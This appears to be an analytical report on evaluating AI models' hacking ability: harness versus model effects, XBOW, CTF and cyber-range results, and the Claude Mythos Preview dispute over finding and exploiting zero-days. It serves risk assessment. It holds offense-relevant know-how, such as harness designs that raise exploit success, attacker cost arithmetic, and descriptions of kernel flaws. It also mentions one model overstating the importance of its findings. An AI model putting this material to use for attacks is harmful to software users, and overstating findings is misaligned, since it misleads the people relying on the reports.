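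Microsoft's AI Red Team, with more than 70 experts, tested whether gpt-5-thinking would produce harmful material, including malware, and found that it typically refused explicit requests for working attack code. These refusals are evidence about the model's safeguards but provide little evidence about its ability.

### XBOW's results

XBOW's harness divides a penetration test among many agents. A coordinator gives each agent a narrow task, the agents use tools built for language models, and separate software checks the exploits they submit. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports the results of replacing XBOW's previous models with GPT-5.

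The previous setup was a mix of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In *Agents Built From Alloys*, Ziegler (2025) explains that the harness randomly picks one of the two models at each step to choose the next action, and each model receives the whole record as if it were its own work. For the benchmark, XBOW tells the agent which part of a website to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, and the agent must demonstrate the flaw. In Ziegler's experiments, each attempt could last up to 80 steps.

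| Measure | Claude/Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks solved | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other setup's finds recovered in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps per exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives on file-read flaws | 18% | 0% |

The second row covers live websites. De Moor and Ziegler don't give the counts, but if both percentages come from one run of each setup on the same targets, GPT-5 found about three times as many flaws as the older models (0.70 / 0.23 ≈ 3). It also missed 30% of the flaws they had found.

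GPT-5 reported almost twice as many file-read flaws, which let an attacker read files that should be private, and produced no false positives on them. It did less well on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. XBOW's checking software sometimes wrongly accepted GPT-5's exploits for these flaws.

The "doubling" fits a test on live targets from HackerOne, a site where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. On the benchmark, it solved only 1.4 times as many tasks with GPT-5, although its failure rate fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%. Ziegler (2026) later wrote in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that GPT-5 had "more than doubled" performance on benchmarks as well as real targets, but the published success rates do not support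 this for the benchmark.

### A model effect and a harness effect

To learn how much a harness adds, a tester needs scores for the same model with and without it, on the same tasks. XBOW published only one column of that comparison:

| Model | Plain harness | XBOW's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not published | 79% |
| Claude/Gemini mix | Not published | 55% |
| o3 | Not published | No score given |

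The difference between the two published scores is a model effect:

79% − 55% = 24 percentage points

The harness effect for GPT-5 would be 79% minus its score on XBOW's benchmark in a plain harness, and nobody outside XBOW can calculate it. De Moor and Ziegler used OpenAI's results to show what GPT-5 could do without XBOW's platform, but OpenAI used different tasks, so its scores can't replace the plain-harness score missing from the table.

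XBOW has a commercial reason to credit its harness, which it sells, but less reason to favour GPT-5 over Claude or Gemini, since it can use any of them. Its comparison between models is therefore more credible than its claim that the platform "unlocked" GPT-5's ability.

Even the 24-point gap partly reflects the harness, because mixing two models is itself a harness technique. XBOW had found that the Claude/Gemini mix beat either model alone, so GPT-5's lead over Sonnet alone would probably have been larger.

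In the July experiments, two runs of the mix of older models together solved 68.8% of the tasks. If the benchmark stayed the same until August, a second run of that mix would have closed more than half of the gap to GPT-5.

### Whether GPT-5 was really no better than o3

XBOW's results cast doubt on OpenAI's ranking of GPT-5 as roughly equal to o3. De Moor and Ziegler say they "didn't get much joy out of o3", whereas GPT-5 was far better than any model they had used before. They also say they are not disputing OpenAI's assessment. Both companies could be right if the two models performed equally in OpenAI's harness but very differently in XBOW's.

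De Moor and Ziegler suggest why this might happen. Early reasoning models tended to plan at length when they should have been exploring. One agent, running DeepSeek R1, thought for many minutes before contacting the website, then wrote an elaborate exploit that got every address on the site wrong. GPT-5 explored more readily and could write long, correct sequences of commands that gathered information and acted on it in a single step.

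XBOW concludes that GPT-5 must have much greater general security expertise than OpenAI's tests revealed. That goes too far, because better exploration and command-writing could produce the same results without any additional security knowledge.

The lack of a score for o3 seriously weakens XBOW's case. Pattern Labs' results are better evidence against the ranking because they include scores for both models, and OpenAI published them alongside its own claim that the models were comparable.

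The "below High" verdict could still be right even if the ranking was wrong, because models below High vary widely in ability. XBOW's agent was already breaking into live websites with older models. If that were enough to reach High, those models would have reached it too.

### GPT-5 in live hacking contests

*GPT-5 at CTFs* describes how Palisade Research entered GPT-5 against people in three online contests, including ASIS CTF, one of the most highly rated of 2025. GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge in ASIS CTF. It came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two contests. The organisers had written new challenges for each event, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

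Palisade used a minimal harness, either pasting the challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT's solution failed, a person showed it the error message, and it corrected the mistake. The model therefore had some human help, though less than Heelan gave o3 in choosing what to examine.

In one ASIS challenge, GPT-5 Pro broke a flawed message-signing scheme in 35 minutes. Only 32 human teams solved it, in a median time of almost six hours. The comparison favors the model because Palisade timed the teams from when the challenge appeared, including any time they spent on other challenges.

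GPT-5 Pro is gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. OpenAI had decided that gpt-5-thinking's results were a good enough guide to Pro's, and reported no separate cyber scores for Pro. All three solutions that Palisade describes in detail came from Pro.

Palisade summarises the ASIS result as outperforming 93% of human experts, but beating 93% of teams in an open contest is a weaker achievement, since not every entrant is an expert. The contests also don't show whether GPT-5 was better than o3, because Palisade did not enter o3. Palisade wrote that AI still needed a harness and human guidance to turn individual exploits into a complete operation, which is consistent with OpenAI's verdict.

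### One harness can favour some models

Using the same harness for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, Ziegler (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at first seemed worse than its predecessors. XBOW had given every model the same number of steps, but Opus 4.7 did less in each one. When Ziegler compared the models by tokens used, Opus 4.7 outperformed Opus 4.6.

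GPT-5 put unusually long sequences of commands into single steps, so the fall from 24 steps to 17 doesn't show that it did less work. If the 80-step limit still applied, these longer sequences may also have raised GPT-5's score. A comparison with equal token budgets would show how large that effect was.

Ziegler's *GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities in XBOW's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 without access to a website's source code also did better than GPT-5 with it. The 40% for GPT-5 doesn't match the 21% of tasks it failed in August 2025. XBOW doesn't explain the difference, so the two sets of figures should not be combined into one trend.

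Ziegler's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 missed 18%, which would put Mythos Preview's miss rate at about 10%, roughly the same as GPT-5.5's. With source code, Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer than Opus 4.6. But once XBOW took its high cost into account, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice.

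XBOW also restricted the agent's access, and Mythos Preview did worse without the live website than without the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. A test in which a model only reads code could therefore miss much of what the model can do when it can try things out.

XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) extended the comparison to cheaper models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2. According to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Ziegler said that such models could now overtake a frontier model if they had more time, whereas half a year earlier they would have lost track on long tasks. Ranking models at equal numbers of steps may therefore give a different order from ranking them at equal spending, which is closer to the choice an attacker faces.

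XBOW had early access to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the last at Anthropic's invitation. It has a business interest in good relations with the developers, but it also published unflattering results, such as Mythos Preview's cost.

### A comparison that isolates the harness

XBOW could measure its harness's contribution by running GPT-5 and o3 in both its own harness and a plain one, with the same tasks and token budget. If its harness improved GPT-5's results much more than o3's, this would support XBOW's claim that its platform brought out something OpenAI's tests had missed. XBOW would need to run each combination several times to separate these effects from chance.

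Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) did something close to this in *Baselines Before Architecture*, using a public set of 104 hacking tasks that XBOW released. They ran GPT-5 through the whole set twice in each of three general coding harnesses, with a limit of $0.75 per task. It solved 70 tasks both times in Codex, 57 and 54 in OpenCode, and 58 and 46 in Pi. Codex cost more than twice as much to run, partly because runs in the other two stopped sooner on many tasks. Some of Codex's advantage therefore came from continuing longer, and gpt-5-thinking may also have stopped too soon on OpenAI's ranges.

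Specialised security harnesses did somewhat better than Codex on a single attempt. One called MAPTA solved 80 of the tasks with GPT-5, according to its developers. But Codex's two runs together solved 81. Instructions written specifically for security testing lowered Codex's average from 70 tasks to 61 in one version and 64 in another.

Dhakal and colleagues also kept Codex and changed the model. GPT-5.2 solved 83 tasks on average and GPT-5.5 solved 96. The newer models had larger budgets, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in Codex added 26 tasks, while moving GPT-5 from Pi to MAPTA added 28. The 28-task gain is less certain because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA. They also had to repair about 40 of the tasks, so their version of the benchmark differed slightly.

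These figures do not transfer to other kinds of hacking. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 on a real university network of about 8,000 machines and scored each agent on the difficulty and severity of the flaws it found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS (the team's own harness), 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent (a simpler research harness). In MAPTA, GPT-5 refused the task and scored nothing.

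By contrast, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench CTFs in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the team attributed to chance. ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of long operations, which matters less in a short exercise on one machine. A developer that tested its harness only on CTFs could therefore conclude that a better harness would add almost nothing.

The ranking of models also changed with the task. In CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench by 45.9% to 35%, but Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the university network, at 23.6. Contrary to XBOW's result, a mix of models that relied mainly on Sonnet 4 scored far above GPT-5 in ARTEMIS, at 95.2. Each combination had only one run on the network, so these differences may be partly luck.

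## Checking whether earlier models could have made the same finds: the Claude Mythos Preview dispute

XBOW kept its harness and swapped in newer models. Outsiders can also test older models on a new model's finds. If already released models can make the same finds, the ability existed earlier, and the developers' verdicts may have understated it. This comparison only counts if the older models do the same task. Giving a model the faulty piece of code doesn't test whether it can find that code itself, and recognising a flaw doesn't show that it can exploit it.

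Claude Mythos Preview set off the best-known dispute of this kind. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

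Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They also reported thousands of other flaws they believed were of high or critical severity. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

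Two patched flaws became the main test cases. For 17 years, a file-sharing service in the FreeBSD operating system copied network data into a space that could be too small for it. With no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview found this flaw and built an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of the machine. The second, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, only lets an attacker crash a machine, but it is much harder to spot. It requires two conditions that look mutually exclusive and can both be true only when the computer's arithmetic overflows.

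After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had also failed to turn any of the flaws it found into an attack that worked over a network. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the most useful earlier statement to check is from March 2026. Anthropic wrote then that Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model's success rate at building exploits by itself was near zero.

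The evidence that Opus 4.6 could find flaws was already strong. On the day of its release, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, all of them checked by people. The model had ordinary tools, such as debuggers and fuzzers, but no specialised harness or instructions. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, it tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then read the history of changes to the code, noticed a security fix, and found another place that needed the same fix.

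### AISLE's reply

Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, argues that Anthropic made the new model look more necessary than it was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he divides the work into jobs that include choosing where to look, recognising a flaw, weeding out false alarms and building an exploit. Anthropic's harness helped with the first job by having the model rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Fort argues that recognising a flaw often takes little ability once a harness has put the right code in front of a model, and that a cheap model can then make up for its weaker reasoning by examining everything.

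To test this, Fort gave the faulty FreeBSD function to eight small or inexpensive models in a single request, without tools. All eight identified the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 came close, but Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

AISLE's own record also supports Fort. By April, he counted more than 180 catalogued vulnerabilities that the company had found in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one release of the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE had used models from several developers and got its best results with models from companies other than Anthropic.

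Fort has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because AISLE sells such a system. Anthropic, which sells models, has the opposite interest.

A reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw, which exposed a weakness in the eight-out-of-eight result. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe every time, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time. These three had described the real flaw correctly, but anyone using them on unfamiliar code could not have trusted their warnings. Fort took this as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, since something has to catch the errors.

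### Putting the search back

Fort's experiment left out the search for the vulnerable code. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files, and he gave the models one function. Some prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is the key to the OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledged both points and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search.

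A week later, AISLE released a simple scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing and then uses it to look for flaws. The scanner tries to reject each report through further rounds of questions. The model can search the rest of the code for evidence, but it never runs the program.

Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model of that generation. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and he examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old. Model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and the accompanying tests totaled less than $100.

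This answers the objection for flaws in general, because nobody told the model where to look. The answer is weaker for the flaw that Mythos Preview found, because Fort retested it by supplying the 1,653-line file that contained it. GPT-5.4 nano found the flaw in two of three runs. Fort reasons that scanning the whole kernel would give the same result, since the scanner treats every file separately. He is right about detection, but the scanner's report of the flaw would also have had to rank among the few dozen that someone read. Fort reports no such retest for the OpenBSD flaw.

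*System Over Model, Tested*, an independent trial by clearbluejar, shows how much the later filtering matters. clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two freely downloadable models on about 50 files from the affected part of FreeBSD. Neither model's first run reported the flaw. Gemma 4 31B had hallucinated a safety check that the code did not contain, but it found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file. GPT-OSS-20b had found the flaw and then discarded it during review. When clearbluejar repeated the review, the flaw passed 11 times out of 14.

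False alarms were a harder problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 reports, of which only one described a real defect, and that defect was not the FreeBSD flaw. clearbluejar then added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut the 30 reports to 5. When clearbluejar separately supplied a report of the FreeBSD flaw, the step kept it in all five trials. The improvement came entirely from the harness, as Fort would predict.

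### Replications with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4

Tests of small models show how little ability some finds require, but tests of the previous frontier models more directly check what their developers had said about them. In April 2026, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reported three runs each of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on five of the published cases. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, gave the model the file. The model divided it into sections, and a separate copy examined each one.

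| Software with the flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

The label "partial" can hide an important failure. In the closest run on wolfSSL, the model identified a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what the check should have prevented, and therefore about the consequences. GPT-5.4's failure on the OpenBSD flaw is also weak evidence, because it had only three runs.

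Niels Provos had an unusual advantage when he tested models on the OpenBSD flaw, because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), which the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC republished from his blog, describes a harness in which one agent coordinates specialised agents through a shared journal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but did not demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 then produced a working demonstration with some steering from Provos.

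Anyone who repeats a known find has the advantage of knowing which program to examine and when to stop. Provos reports several new finds, which avoid this problem. Opus 4.6 found a flaw in a widely used media program, though he had to help with the final demonstration. In the same harness, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a common software library and produced the evidence confirming it. An investigation cost roughly $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Provos has not named the affected projects because their maintainers are still preparing fixes, so outsiders cannot yet check these finds.

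Neither Vidoc nor Fort had a model build a working exploit. Fort did ask his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several proposed plausible approaches, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to fit its attack into the limited space. He concedes that this kind of invention may separate Mythos Preview from the others, but adds that defenders need it less often than they need reliable discovery and repair. This is a reasonable point about defence, but anyone judging attack capability has to consider what an attacker needs.

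### A large gain in building exploits

Anthropic's experiments are more informative about exploits because old and new Claude models took the same tests. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published results on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model received the vulnerable program and the patch that fixed it, and had up to 300 turns. Across six attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code it chose on 21 of the 41. No other model in that harness did so for any flaw. One other model on the public leaderboard did so for two flaws, using a private harness.

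They also ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, with a two-hour limit and some protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including exploits that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) distinguished triggering a known flaw from exploiting it. They gave Claude models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows, with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. The table also includes a test by Carlini and colleagues, in which each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and tried to cause the most serious crash it could.

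| Test | Mythos Preview | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: triggered, of 18 flaws | 14 | Opus 4.8: 11 |
| Firefox: exploited | 8 | Opus 4.8: 2; Opus 4.6: 1 |
| Windows: triggered, of 21 flaws | 18 | Opus 4.8: 15; Sonnet 4.6: 13 |
| Windows: exploited | 8 | 0 |
| Open-source programs: crashes at the two lowest severity levels | 595 | Opus 4.6: about 250–275 |
| Open-source programs: full control of the program | 10 | Opus 4.6: 0 |

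In all three tests, Mythos Preview's lead is modest at the first stage and very large at the second. Anthropic ran the tests, and it benefits if customers believe its model is exceptional. But the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts for its benchmark, and the graders in the Firefox and Windows tests ran each exploit to see whether it worked.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four benchmarks, and Anthropic itself ran the model on three of them, so the index is not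 fully independent confirmation.

### An unclear gain in finding flaws

Epoch AI was much less certain about discovery. It found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

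The rise coincides with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and a similar effort with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Separating the two causes would require giving both models the same code and budget.

The crash test on open-source programs comes closest to this. Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many low-severity crashes as Opus 4.6, but each model had only one run per entry point. Fort guessed that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. If so, and if the runs were of similar length, an equal budget would give Opus 4.6 about five runs for each run of Mythos Preview. The extra runs could remove much of the difference, but Anthropic did not report a comparison at equal budgets.

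The sceptics' favourite example is the data-transfer program curl. After its developers had used several AI scanners on it, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools had already found the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview would otherwise have discovered.

But AISLE later reported that it had found six of the ten curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication on August 28, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none. Fort has gone further, writing that Mythos Preview is not significantly better at finding zero-days than much cheaper models with special training and a good harness. The curl results show that AISLE's whole system can find flaws that Anthropic's missed, but comparing the models themselves would require testing Mythos Preview inside AISLE's harness.

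Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's real advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Being able to build an exploit helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. But users' experience is mixed. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives when it used Mythos Preview with two other models. XBOW found Mythos Preview less impressive at validating exploits and said it sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

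### The simulated network

Carrying out a complete operation is a separate skill, and AISI had tested older models for it on the same range, The Last Ones. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Both models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The comparison gives no sign that earlier testers had overlooked an ability to complete such an attack, although larger budgets or a better harness might still have helped.

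GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview's results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable. On AISI's expert-level CTFs, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

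Both results changed within weeks. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 successes out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Even this gap could be chance, because two equally good models would split nine successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. Epoch AI says confusion between the two versions of Mythos Preview is one reason people disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 had matched it.

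GPT-5.5's results show that Anthropic's lead on this kind of test was short-lived, but a newer model's results cannot show that someone misjudged an older model. The same applies to the argument Uren (2026) made in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. If freely available models have since closed the gap, withholding Mythos Preview may protect fewer people, but the accuracy of a February verdict depends on what the models available in February could do.

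### Which earlier verdicts are in doubt

Anthropic's March statement about Opus 4.6 holds up fairly well. Outsiders confirmed that the model was good at finding flaws, and the later tests confirmed that it rarely built exploits by itself on well-protected software.

However, "near zero" does not mean that the older models were unable to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company had used Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Heelan's agents, some running the older Opus 4.5, had also built exploits for the much smaller program QuickJS in January. It is therefore safer to conclude that older models could not exploit hard targets alone than that they would give an expert little help.

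The dispute casts more doubt on verdicts that treat a model as weak at finding flaws because it did poorly on exploits, CTFs or ranges. GPT-5.4 nano could not reliably produce output in the format Fort's scanner needed, yet it pointed him to real bugs in the FreeBSD kernel. A developer could have discovered this before release, since the scanner is a single file of about 1,700 lines. The developer would also have needed someone to review the best few dozen reports, because the automatic checks alone left hundreds.

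## Deciding whether a single zero-day contradicts a below-threshold verdict

A model can find a zero-day and still be below its developer's threshold. The find counts against the verdict only if it meets the threshold's wording, which makes the verdict false, or if it shows a skill that the developer's reasoning relied on the model not having. In the second case, that reasoning is flawed, but the verdict may still be true for other reasons.

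A single success refutes a developer's claim that models "cannot" do something. In July 2024, Wan and colleagues at Meta wrote that current models could not do the many-step reasoning needed to find flaws in real software. Three months later, Google's Big Sleep agent found such a flaw in SQLite using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already available in July. People had narrowed the search, and Google may have updated the model in the meantime, but the discovery still made such a broad claim hard to defend.

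A claim about a rate is harder to refute with a single example. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at building exploits by itself, although the model had built two in several hundred attempts. The claim was true despite those two successes, and a third would not have made it false. Only a clearly higher success rate under similar conditions would refute it.

OpenAI judged o3 to be below High mainly because of the model's results in professional CTFs and its failures on cyber ranges. It did not say that o3 was unable to find an unknown flaw in real software, so Heelan's zero-day did not contradict any of its stated reasons. To contradict the verdict itself, a find would have to come close to the High threshold, which is automating either a whole operation or both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter. Five tests help to judge how close a find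 comes.

### Located or exploited

A flaw that the model located but did not exploit meets only half of OpenAI's vulnerability clause. OpenAI also stressed exploits in its later descriptions of the High level. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* summarises a December 2025 description, in which a High-level model could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies.

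An AI agent that knows about a flaw often can't exploit it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 real flaws for which researchers had earned rewards, and scored detecting, exploiting and patching separately. When given a specific flaw, OpenAI's Codex exploited it 32.5% of the time and patched it 90% of the time. Claude Code exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5%. An agent can therefore understand a flaw well enough to patch it but still be unable to exploit it.

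An attempt can also stop partway to a working exploit. In its Firefox test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted 29 attempts that gained control of the processor's registers (the small stores that hold the values it is working on) but went no further. It counted these separately from the working exploits.

A model that only locates flaws may still be close to exploiting them, because an exploit usually needs several steps to work in succession. If a model completes each of five independent steps 60% of the time, it completes the whole exploit about 8% of the time (0.6^5). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 59% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step can turn a model that rarely exploits anything into one that often does, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model that only locates flaws is far below the threshold.

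### Severity and defences

The rewards in BountyBench ranged from $10 to $30,485, which gives some idea of how much the value of a flaw can vary. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that Google classed 350 of the 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August 2026 as high-risk, or about 3%. If we know only that a model found a zero-day, the flaw was most likely not high-risk.

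However, several modest flaws can be serious in combination. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab used a custom harness to search for flaws in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. An attacker could chain the flaws it found to run their own code on another machine. Scoring the severity of each flaw separately would not have revealed this.

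An exploit that works only with the target's defences switched off is poor evidence that a model can exploit hardened targets. Linux, for example, can place its kernel at an unpredictable location in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to aim at a particular piece of code.

OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios, about attacks that depend on a model working for a long time and trying many things, that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". This is a good reason to doubt that a model could complete a whole operation through persistence alone. It applies much less to finding flaws, because an attacker can read source code on a private computer for as long as they like without setting off an alarm.

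### The human's share

Heelan chose the target, the class of bug and the code o3 would examine, then picked out the true report. A Quarkslab researcher validated the findings and guided the process. Both results reflect the combined work of a person and a model, while OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a model automates.

What the person could do without the model also matters. Heelan had already found flaws in ksmbd by hand. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, by contrast, used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, including one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him as saying he had never found this kind of flaw before.

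Carlini is an expert, so his findings don't show what a beginner could do. But he did more with the model than he had managed alone. That matters more under Google's threshold than under OpenAI's, because Google's concerns the extra help a model gives attackers.

### Hit rate and cost

A hit rate has to be read together with the cost of each attempt and of checking what it produces. If p is the chance that a run finds the flaw, r the cost of a run, f the average number of false reports per run, and v the cost of checking one report, then the expected cost of a true find is roughly

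(r + f × v) / p

If p = 1% and there is one false report for every two runs, the ratio of false to true reports is close to Heelan's estimate of 50 to 1. At illustrative prices of $1 per run and $50 for an expert's half-hour check, a find costs about $2,600, of which running the model accounts for only $100. If software could check a report for $1, the total would fall to $150. The expense of overcoming a low hit rate therefore depends on the cost of checking reports.

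### Once or across many targets

Finding a single zero-day may depend heavily on luck or a well-chosen target. A systematic series, in which testers apply a fixed procedure to many pieces of code and report failures as well as successes, is much stronger evidence. The kernel vulnerabilities Carlini found fall in between, because there were several but all in one program.

### The case that one find is enough

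In June 2025, a forum user called sanxiyn replied to Stein-Perlman's criticism of the developers' tests, writing that Claude Sonnet 4 could find zero-days and that disclosure was under way. The user added that anyone who couldn't get the model to do this had a "skill issue", meaning that the tester was at fault.

The comment gives no count, target or severity, so it is weak evidence about Sonnet 4. It is stronger as an argument about tests, because one success shows that a model has a skill, however many tests it failed. If a developer's verdict depends on the model lacking that skill, one genuine zero-day is enough to refute it.

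Heelan's setup had no tools, and a better one might also have found more. The low hit rate is little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one success, and at 1% per run, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Willison (2026) quotes the former vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks this work may suit language models better than any other work in software engineering, partly because it consists of searches in which the program's response to each attempt shows whether it worked.

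Pointing out that an expert was involved doesn't help much either, because some attackers are experts. Experts can also build their knowledge into a harness and share it, as AISLE did when it released its scanner.

### The case that one find is not enough

The main objection to counting a single zero-day as a contradiction is that the thresholds describe something other than finding one flaw. OpenAI's threshold is about automation, and a model that reports one real flaw among 50 false ones has automated very little if a specialist must choose the code and sort the reports. The model may still be unable to exploit the flaw or carry out the later steps of an intrusion.

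sanxiyn's remark about skill can also support this side. If only skilled people can get zero-days out of a model, then their skill is part of the result, and an unskilled attacker with the same model would not get it. The remark shows that developers need skilled testers, but it doesn't show that the model has crossed a threshold that requires it to work by itself.

Even a partly successful attack on a simulated network is better evidence about the operations clause than a flaw found by reading source code. Schneier, in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, highlighted the simulated networks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke into with standard tools.

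I think the objection holds for o3 but is getting weaker, because much of what Heelan did can now be automated. Once software can choose the code and reject the false reports, the same find with the same model would be judged quite differently under OpenAI's wording.

### Why a published find is a biased sample

After a release, many people use the new model to look for security flaws, but mostly only those who succeed write about it. A rare exception is *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, a March 2025 post by a founder of a start-up that used models to look for security problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had quickly improved the start-up's results, but the founder found later models disappointing.

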